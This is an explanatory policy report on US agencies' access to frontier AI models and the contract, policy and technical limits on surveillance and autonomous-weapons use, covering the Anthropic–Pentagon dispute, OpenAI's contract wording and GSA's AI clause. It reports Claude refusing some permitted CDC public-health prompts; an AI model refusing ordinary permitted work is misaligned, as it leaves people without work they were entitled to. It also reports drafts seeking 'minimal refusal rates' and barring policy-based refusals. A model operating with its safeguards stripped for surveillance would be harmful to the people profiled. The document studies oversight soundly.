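# Oversight of government agencies' use of frontier AI models under contracts and agreements

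## How agencies obtain frontier models and where the limits come from

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The leading American ones come from a few private companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The US military and federal law enforcement agencies now use them to write software, sort tips from the public, analyze case files and support military operations. Agencies get the models under agreements with outside companies, and many of those agreements limit what an agency may do with them. The most disputed limits concern mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without a human decision. Oversight means checking whether an agency keeps to the limits in its agreements, and acting when it does not.

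### Routes of access

The simplest route is a contract with the company that makes the model. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for use in warfighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). These were prototype agreements, in which the companies agreed to build and test new tools rather than deliver a finished product, as they would in an ordinary purchase.

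Much of what the public knows about the text of these agreements comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained. Under all four agreements, the companies can receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. Later amendments added products, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

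Agencies can also buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office. GSA (2025) announced the first such deal on August 6, 2025, offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a deal with Anthropic that could extend to Congress and the courts. In September 2026, GSA moved from trial prices to a 27-month offer of OpenAI's models at half the usual rate, with no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can also use that offer, and they can order directly or through resellers and cloud marketplaces. A city police department could therefore get the same model as a federal agency, and get it through a reseller rather than directly from OpenAI.

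Agencies often have no contract with the developer and instead get the model through a platform partner, a contractor or cloud provider that offers another company's model inside its own product. Anthropic's Claude entered classified military work through the data-analysis company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The FBI gets models through its cloud providers because of cost. Its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said in August 2026 that buying directly was "a little steep", according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). She added that the bureau can "plug and play", swapping one model for another.

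When an agency gets a model through a platform partner, two contracts set the limits, one between the developer and the partner and one between the partner and the agency. A restriction in the developer's contract binds the agency only if the partner's contract with the agency repeats it. The partner may also have little influence over the developer. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs but has only a non-negotiable click-through agreement with its AI provider.

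Separate agreements cover deployment on classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The deals cover two security tiers, Impact Level 6 for classified data and Impact Level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive data. These networks are national security systems, meaning government computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and many of the rules for ordinary federal systems do not apply to them. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had clearance to operate on these networks.

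Anthropic was not on the list. It had refused to put its models on classified networks without contract terms against domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation can exclude a supplier from government contracts, and Anthropic is fighting it in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other companies by September.

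Testing agreements give the government access to models for evaluation and research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and that the companies supply some versions with reduced safeguards. Government testers can therefore work with models that refuse less than the ones on sale.

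### Law enforcement uses in the public inventories

Federal law requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and these inventories are the best public source on law enforcement's use of AI. Three Palantir products appeared for the first time in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January 2026 inventory, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses one of them, ELITE, to extract information from rap sheets and warrants for deportation officers. Another uses commercially available language models to review and categorize incoming tips. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department office that supports federal prosecutors has used a Palantir generative AI tool since June 2025 to integrate and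 analyze case information.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement uses are included by default, but an agency can remove them from the category. DHS removed ELITE on the ground that the tool produces only standardized address data. But an officer needs an address to find someone, so whether the safeguards should apply to ELITE depends largely on how "principal" is interpreted.

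The inventories leave out a lot. The government-wide total for 2025 was about 3,600 uses, which excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) does not require individual entries for commercial off-the-shelf products; agencies certify that such uses exist and report them together. A chatbot subscription, the most common way to use a frontier model, may therefore barely appear in an inventory. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, and by August Noyes counted 139 approved ones. Inventories also often leave vendors unnamed. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* found that all but one of the bureau's high-impact uses ran on systems from unnamed vendors. Outsiders often cannot tell which model an agency is using, or whether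 it is a frontier model.

Agencies can also be late to update their public AI inventories. ICE's real-time translation service, a high-impact tool for immigration interviews, had been running for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

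### Five sources of a limit

A prohibition on an agency's use of a model for some purpose can come from any of five sources, which differ in who can change them and how fast.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Months to years |
| Agency policy | The agency's leadership, or OMB for government-wide rules | Days to months; a waiver can take effect at once |
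| Contract term | The agency and the company together | Days to months |
| Company usage policy | The company alone | A day |
| Technical restriction | Whoever controls the running model | Hours to weeks |

Statutes are the hardest to change, and most of the relevant ones predate frontier models. Surveillance law, for example, protects US persons (mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents) more strongly than foreigners abroad. It also puts fewer conditions on commercially available information, meaning personal data bought from brokers, such as phone location records, than on data that agencies compel a company to hand over. New legislation is slow. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October 2026 proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would make companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more report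 security incidents within 72 hours. Even if the bill passed, the defense secretary would then have 180 days to write the regulations.

An agency's own policy can be much more specific than a statute, but the agency can also undo it. In October 2026 DHS issued a new AI directive that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). These prohibitions may still be useful, since most staff will follow them most of the time, but they give little protection against a decision by the department's leadership because one official can waive them.

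Contract terms are more durable than policy as long as both sides want the deal, because changing them requires both to agree. There are two main kinds. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid; variants say "all lawful purposes" or, as in the May 2026 agreements, "lawful operational use". A named prohibition rules out a specified use even if the law allows it. Both kinds are less permanent than they look. OpenAI's July 2025 agreement had been substantially amended by February 27, 2026, in a deal that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". An agency that dislikes one company's terms can also take its work to another, as the Pentagon did.

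A usage policy is a company's written rules on what its model may be used for, and it binds a customer only if the contract makes it binding. Companies can change these policies as they choose. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable ban on surveillance and weapons work the following year, according to The Intercept. The government can also try to override a policy. An early 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a standard clause for its AI contracts, would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose." It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts. By June GSA had retreated from that license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

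Technical restrictions can stop a use as it happens, which a contract cannot do. A company's safety stack consists of refusal training (teaching the model to decline certain requests), classifiers (separate programs that flag or block text) and monitoring that it runs with or around the model. But the people who run the stack can loosen it, and the customer may ask them to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which the military sought "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision, but even as drafts they show that someone considered refusals negotiable.

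A company or an agency can quickly change the limits that address frontier models specifically. The limits that are hard to change include little that is specific to these models.

### What a limit needs in order to hold

Wherever a limit comes from, it needs four things if it is to restrain an agency that would rather ignore it:

1. A clear rule, so that two people reading it separately would agree on whether a given use breaks it.
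2. A record of use, made at the time, that shows who used the model and for what.
3. Someone independent who reads the record, meaning a person whose job does not depend on the agency's approval.
4. A consequence, such as suspended access, discipline, a lost contract or a court order.

If one part of oversight is missing, the others usually don't work. Nobody can enforce even a precise rule against uses that left no record, and complete logs don't deter violations unless someone reads them.

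OMB's rule on high-impact AI gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeal procedures in place, and required them to discontinue any high-impact use that fell short. DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July. FedScoop found that in that inventory ICE had moved a license plate reading tool from operational use back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the rule's minimum practices, and had deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. The Justice Department had posted no update by August. Its January inventory had shown nine high-impact FBI tools in use, for which the bureau had completed none of the required steps.

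DHS may have done the work on time and published it late, but the public record is too thin to tell. Reporters and advocacy groups noticed the changes, but they have no power to inspect a system or switch it off. The rule's definition left room to exclude many tools, and the agencies decided for themselves which tools it covered. They also had to impose the penalty on themselves.

### Why older surveillance programs are relevant

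Outsiders cannot yet run even this much of the test on military and intelligence use of frontier models. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran.

Older information-sharing and surveillance programs are better documented than agencies' use of language models. Fusion centers are state or local offices where police and federal agencies pool and analyze information. Data-sharing agreements let one agency search another's files on stated conditions, and large surveillance databases have rules on who may search them and why. In each case an agency gains a powerful capability under written limits, and whoever set the limits usually cannot see how the agency uses it. Several of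 these agencies now use language models. The older programs also have the problem of onward sharing, in which data, access or output passes to a body that was not party to the original agreement. Most importantly, inspectors general, who audit and investigate US agencies from within and report to the agency's head and to Congress, have read the logs of some of these programs and published their findings.

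The comparison is imperfect, partly because a general-purpose model has open-ended uses. A license plate database is for looking up license plates, so its designers can list the permitted reasons for a search and make each user pick one. A general-purpose model can be used to draft a memo or rank a list of suspects through the same text box. ICE is planning an assistant that it describes as a secure access point to large language models (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*). Approving a tool like that does very little to determine what people will use it for. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, 1.3 million people entered tens of millions of prompts in the first five months.

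Unlike a database, which returns what someone put into it, a model can also combine scattered records and conclude that a person is probably undocumented, or ill, or the author of an anonymous post, even when no record says so. Narrower software already makes some inferences of this kind. The federal firearms bureau, the ATF, uses machine learning to identify "atypical" air travel. A frontier model can attempt such inferences for almost any question an analyst asks. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that AI tools joined to the FBI's existing databases would allow fairly complete profiles of "just about anybody in this country". Rules on collecting and sharing data do not easily cover such a profile, because the agency may have obtained all the underlying data lawfully.

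Both differences suggest that limits which failed for databases will be even harder to keep for models. However, a model's log can preserve the user's whole request and the whole answer, while a database log often holds little more than a name, a time and a reason chosen from a menu. If agencies keep the model logs and let an independent auditor read them, the auditor could learn more about how an analyst used a model than inspectors general ever learned about a database search.

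## How contracts word the limits

Even with a complete log of an analyst's prompts, an auditor needs a rule to check them against. For military use of frontier models, that rule is mostly a few sentences in a contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over those sentences through the winter of 2025–26, and OpenAI then signed a contract with different wording.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had access through platform partners to Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Those partners accepted a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence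 analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These prohibitions name specific uses, so they still apply even if a government lawyer finds a statute that permits those uses. But they are vague, at least as the ruling describes them. It is unclear how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", or how much a human must do before a strike stops being autonomous. Careful readers would agree about the extreme cases but could easily disagree about those in between. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

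### The talks from December to March

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026.

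The talks started badly in early December, when Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States and a Claude model that could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer outraged Michael. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions.

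On January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy does not define "lawful" or name anyone to decide what is lawful, so the department's own lawyers decide first. The order also left Michael little room to agree to a named prohibition.

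Amodei sent a detailed proposal on January 15, explaining it in terms of how the models behave and fail. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. He wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

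At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline.

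The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been close to agreement. On March 4, after the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". According to a second-hand account on Coinlive, a news aggregator, Amodei told staff in an internal memo that the Pentagon had asked, near the end of the talks, to remove a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". If the account is right, the remaining disagreement was about buying large data sets on Americans and analyzing them with a model, a much narrower matter than the public quarrel suggested.

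### OpenAI's published terms

Hours after the Anthropic deal collapsed, OpenAI reached an agreement that accepted the "any lawful use" language, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, the company published extracts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and announced three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions.

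The limits in the contract text are narrower than those in the announcement. The contract first allows use "for all lawful purposes" and then qualifies each limit it sets.

The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" could allow a model to rank targets for an officer who approves the list in seconds. The condition about human control matters more, because the prohibition doesn't apply where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under law, regulation or Department policy.

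The February text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any constraint, such as a date range or a supervisor's signature, would put monitoring outside this ban. "Private information" also may not cover data that anyone can buy or posts that anyone can read. The text requires intelligence work to comply with the Constitution, several statutes and Pentagon directives, which already bound the department.

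Repeating existing law in a contract has some value because it makes an illegal use a breach of contract too, and OpenAI has said it could terminate the contract over a violation. But under the February text, OpenAI could object to very little unless the Pentagon was already breaking a rule.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced two additional sentences in its Pentagon agreement on March 2. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. The Pentagon "understands" this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information.

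The new sentences are a real improvement. They omit the words "unconstrained" and "mass", so on its face the limit protects even a single person. In that respect it is broader than Anthropic's prohibition. It also mentions commercially available information, which the February text did not.

The remaining doubts are about three expressions.

Critics first attacked the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the qualifier a "get out of jail free card". The article describes a 2013 Senate hearing at which James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, then added "not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the agency routinely collected such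 data. When intelligence agencies gather Americans' data while targeting foreigners, they call the collection "incidental" and regard it as lawful.

A test of intention has a legitimate purpose, because an analyst working on a foreign target will come across Americans, and without the test every accidental find would be a breach. A contract could require the analyst to report or delete accidental results. The published text does not require this, nor does it address a danger Anthropic had raised in the negotiations, that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

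The published terms do not define "surveillance." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

"Consistent with applicable laws", which opens the first of the new sentences, could mean either that the prohibition fits with existing law or that it covers only what the law already forbids. Under the second reading, the March additions change almost nothing. The first reading is probably better, because the sentence on commercial data would have little purpose if it covered only purchases that were already illegal.

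However, OpenAI and the Pentagon may not agree on this. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercial data at scale. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data with its lawyers' approval. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security attorney, suggested that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. Sam Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. If so, the Pentagon's understanding is likely to prevail in day-to-day use.

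OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two sentences that OpenAI quoted as new contract language includes this affirmation. Rozenshtein thought that such a restriction belongs in the contract and that only publishing the contract would settle the question.

### Whether the contract freezes the law

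A limit that depends on "applicable law" can change when the law changes. OpenAI says its contract addresses this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits.

The published contract text mostly doesn't tie its references to a particular version of a law or policy. One reference has a date that could do this. The requirement for testing before deployment cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023". The sentence about human control cites only "Department policy", with no date. The surveillance terms mention the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times since. Elsewhere the contract refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD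 directives", which most readers would take to mean whatever applies on the day the model is used.

A drafter could have frozen the rules by adding "as in effect on the date of this agreement". The unpublished part of the contract may contain such a phrase, but the sentences OpenAI released to support its claim do not.

Crowell & Moring (2026) expect the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, OpenAI could argue from the dated reference that the 2023 testing rules still bind the department, but it would have a weak argument that the old rule on human control does.

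### What the released contract papers add

OpenAI's extracts were the only public text from the classified agreements until The Intercept published its account of the contract papers in September 2026. The papers include OpenAI's February 27 amendment, which extended its work to classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

The amendment confirms OpenAI's statement that its engineers will work inside the military, and the Pentagon can send them to settings as close to operations as the combatant commands. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard. But as The Intercept describes the contract, their job is to help government staff set up and use the system, which is different from checking on those staff.

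The "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted, may specify who checks compliance. It could describe OpenAI's right to monitor the Pentagon or the Pentagon's right to monitor OpenAI, and the heading doesn't indicate which. None of the released papers from Google or xAI has such a section, possibly only because the government has not yet released their classified agreements.

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" concerns a different document, a version of the contract numbered P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003.

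Biddle had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released papers was marked "draft". A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, and days after that called the document "not the final version". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase and the company rejected it. The Pentagon denied only that the phrase is in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

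Both statements could be true. A clerical mistake is plausible, since contract versions often circulate under the same number, but the Pentagon had not produced the correct version when Biddle published the story. The February 27 amendment also has a "Mission Models" section, and the government redacted its text too. Until someone releases the correct version or the amendment's redacted section, the parties' statements are the only evidence that the phrase was removed.

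A requirement that the company minimize refusals would matter even in a contract that strictly prohibits surveillance. A model that refuses to profile protesters stops the work whether or not the analyst has read the contract. If the company must minimize refusals, the prohibition depends on the analyst's own restraint or on someone reading the logs afterward.

### The civilian clause

GSA's first draft of a standard clause for civilian agencies, dated March 6, went further than the Pentagon's instruction. Besides the irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose", it included a rule that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. A company would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but it could have kept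 the refusals it had trained into the model.

Under the draft's last paragraph, an agency and a contractor could still revise the license in an individual order. The company could have sought a named prohibition this way, but it would have had to negotiate one with each agency.

GSA postponed the clause within weeks and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The June 17 version was much milder. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* reports that the license in this version covered only "the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and only the product's commercially available features. The revision also dropped the rule against refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding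 Requirements* (2026).

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it in late September as a "class deviation", a policy that applies ahead of formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may choose to add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists the main changes since June, and none is to the license, which suggests that the narrower wording survived.

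The final clause still overrides any conflicting usage terms, including click-through agreements, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March version would have overridden a company's ban on surveillance, because the ban conflicted with a license for any lawful purpose. If the license covers only the work in the order and the features on general sale, a ban may not conflict with it. A company could argue that the government bought a product that won't track people. Contracting officers might disagree, and no published decision settles the question.

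On October 27, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies 40% off token-based use of Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Most of the clause protects the government from its suppliers. Contractors must report a material breach within 72 hours and a weakening of the model's safety guardrails within seven days, and the government can suspend use at any time. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. Protecting these records is sensible because they could expose an investigation. But they would also show that an agency was misusing a model, so treating them as protected government data could make it harder for a company to tell anyone about the misuse.

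Civil liberties groups mostly welcomed the final version. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, calling it a "significant improvement". Anex-Ries still saw a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", but was worried about political pressure over the content of answers rather than surveillance.

### One request under each wording

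Applying each wording to the same request makes the differences easier to see. An agency has bought phone location records from a data broker. An analyst there asks a model to find the phones that were at a protest, match them to public social media posts and write a profile of each owner. The analyst works in a military office for the Pentagon's wordings and in a civilian one for GSA's.

| Wording | Is the request allowed? | What the answer depends on |
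|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No, if the protest was large | How many people count as "mass" |
| "Any lawful use" | Yes, if lawful | Government lawyers' reading of surveillance law |
| OpenAI's terms of February 28 | Probably, with a foreign intelligence purpose and some limit on the search | "Unconstrained" and "private information" |
| OpenAI's terms with the March 2 additions | No, if Americans are the target | "Intentionally" and "surveillance" |
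| GSA's March draft | Yes, if lawful, and company policy could not block it | The same law |
| GSA's June revision | Only if it falls within the order | How broadly the agency described the work |

If the analyst wants profiles of a dozen organizers instead of the whole crowd, Anthropic's prohibition may not apply, but the March 2 language still does. If the analyst asks for several hundred profiles one at a time, no single prompt would look like mass surveillance, and only someone reading the whole log would notice the pattern.

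If the analyst is looking for agents of a foreign government who may have been in the crowd, the search has the "defined foreign intelligence purpose" in OpenAI's February text. The March 2 language is also weaker here, because the analyst knows that most of the phones belong to Americans but isn't looking for Americans, and the government has long treated that kind of collection as incidental. Anthropic's prohibition, at least as the court describes it, doesn't depend on the purpose of a search, so it would still forbid this one.

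None of these wordings clearly protects a foreign student on a visa who attended the same protest. OpenAI's terms cover US persons and nationals, and Anthropic's cover Americans.

The GSA revision gives the least predictable result, because it depends on the wording of an order whose writer may never have thought about protests. An order for help with drafting documents would not cover the search, but one for "investigative analysis" probably would.

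### The argument over a supplier's veto

The wording reflects a disagreement about who should set the limits. Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

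The democratic argument has force because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the chief executive of an AI company. Companies also change their usage policies for commercial reasons, so a military that depends on several suppliers could face several sets of rules, none of which the public chose. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Biddle it was worrying that private corporations now make determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". This objection applies to companies with permissive policies as much as to those with restrictive ones.

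Safeguards can also cause practical problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards Anthropic had not adapted to public health work. The company worked with the agency to fix the problem, but in a military emergency there might be no time to fix a similar one.

In its February statement, Anthropic justified its prohibition on autonomous weapons by saying that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for the purpose, and said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. A supplier knows things about its product's failures that a buyer may not, and sellers of other dangerous equipment routinely specify what it is not fit for. But this argument weakens as models improve. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before approving it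 for operations, and if its tests one day showed a model to be reliable enough, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the prohibition.

In a statement that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei argued against surveillance on the grounds that AI can now combine harmless-looking records of movements, browsing and associations into a detailed portrait of any American. Legislators wrote the existing rules when doing this to everyone took too much labor. The argument holds even if the model works as intended, so it rests on a political judgment, which a company has less standing to make than a technical one. An explicit prohibition in the contract is also most useful here, because a use that the law already forbids hardly needs one.

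"Veto" is a misleading word for most of what Anthropic asked for, because a prohibition that both sides sign before work starts doesn't let the supplier make decisions about particular operations. The Pentagon had worked under the same two prohibitions and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they applied. The U.S. District Court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. The Pentagon also relied on an Anthropic executive's questioning of Claude's use in an operation, but nobody disputes that Amodei then told the department the company had no objection.

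The proposed telephone call is the exception. If the Pentagon must reach a company for permission during an attack, the company has something like a veto, even if it would be reluctant to use it. Anthropic apparently meant the call as a way to loosen the rule in an emergency. A safer term would let a named official suspend the prohibition and require that official to notify the company and Congress afterward.

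The Pentagon's argument for elected government also supports legislation by Congress, which is elected and could write either of Anthropic's prohibitions into law, so that no supplier would need to defend it. The administration has moved toward excluding such terms from contracts. According to Crowell & Moring, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

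## What "lawful use" permits

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the analyst with the phone location records may go ahead unless a law forbids it. Congress has never passed a general law on what agencies may do with a frontier model, so the limits come from older rules, most written for wiretaps, soldiers and weapons. These rules mainly control how an agency obtains information, and few control what it does with information it already holds, which is the part of the work that a language model makes easy.

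### Warrants and wiretaps

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search usually needs a judge's warrant to count as reasonable. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as bank statements and dialed phone numbers. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. FBI agents investigating store robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that demanding a week or more of such records from a phone company is a search and normally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security".

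The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States. An agency must generally first show a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Officials who carry out electronic surveillance without legal authority commit a crime. But Congress defined "electronic surveillance" as acquiring information with a device, in four listed situations. The definition does not cover an analyst running a model over messages the agency has already lawfully obtained, because the analyst acquires nothing new.

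### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of FISA let agencies skip the individual court orders when the target was a foreigner abroad. The court approved general procedures once a year, and the government then directed American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies also receive messages that Americans send to a target, and can search for those messages without a warrant.

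Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because existing court authorizations stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court reportedly issued the latest authorization in March, and it ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, but they will still have the messages they collected earlier, which a model can analyze.

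The expiry also removed lesser-known provisions that had required a court order to target an American abroad. Unless Congress restores them, the main protection for Americans abroad will be an executive order that requires only the attorney general's approval.

Congress has not decided the future of Section 702. One bill, H.R. 8035, would extend it unchanged, and another, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to restore the section through the annual defense bill before the new Congress begins. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil society groups oppose including it without a warrant requirement.

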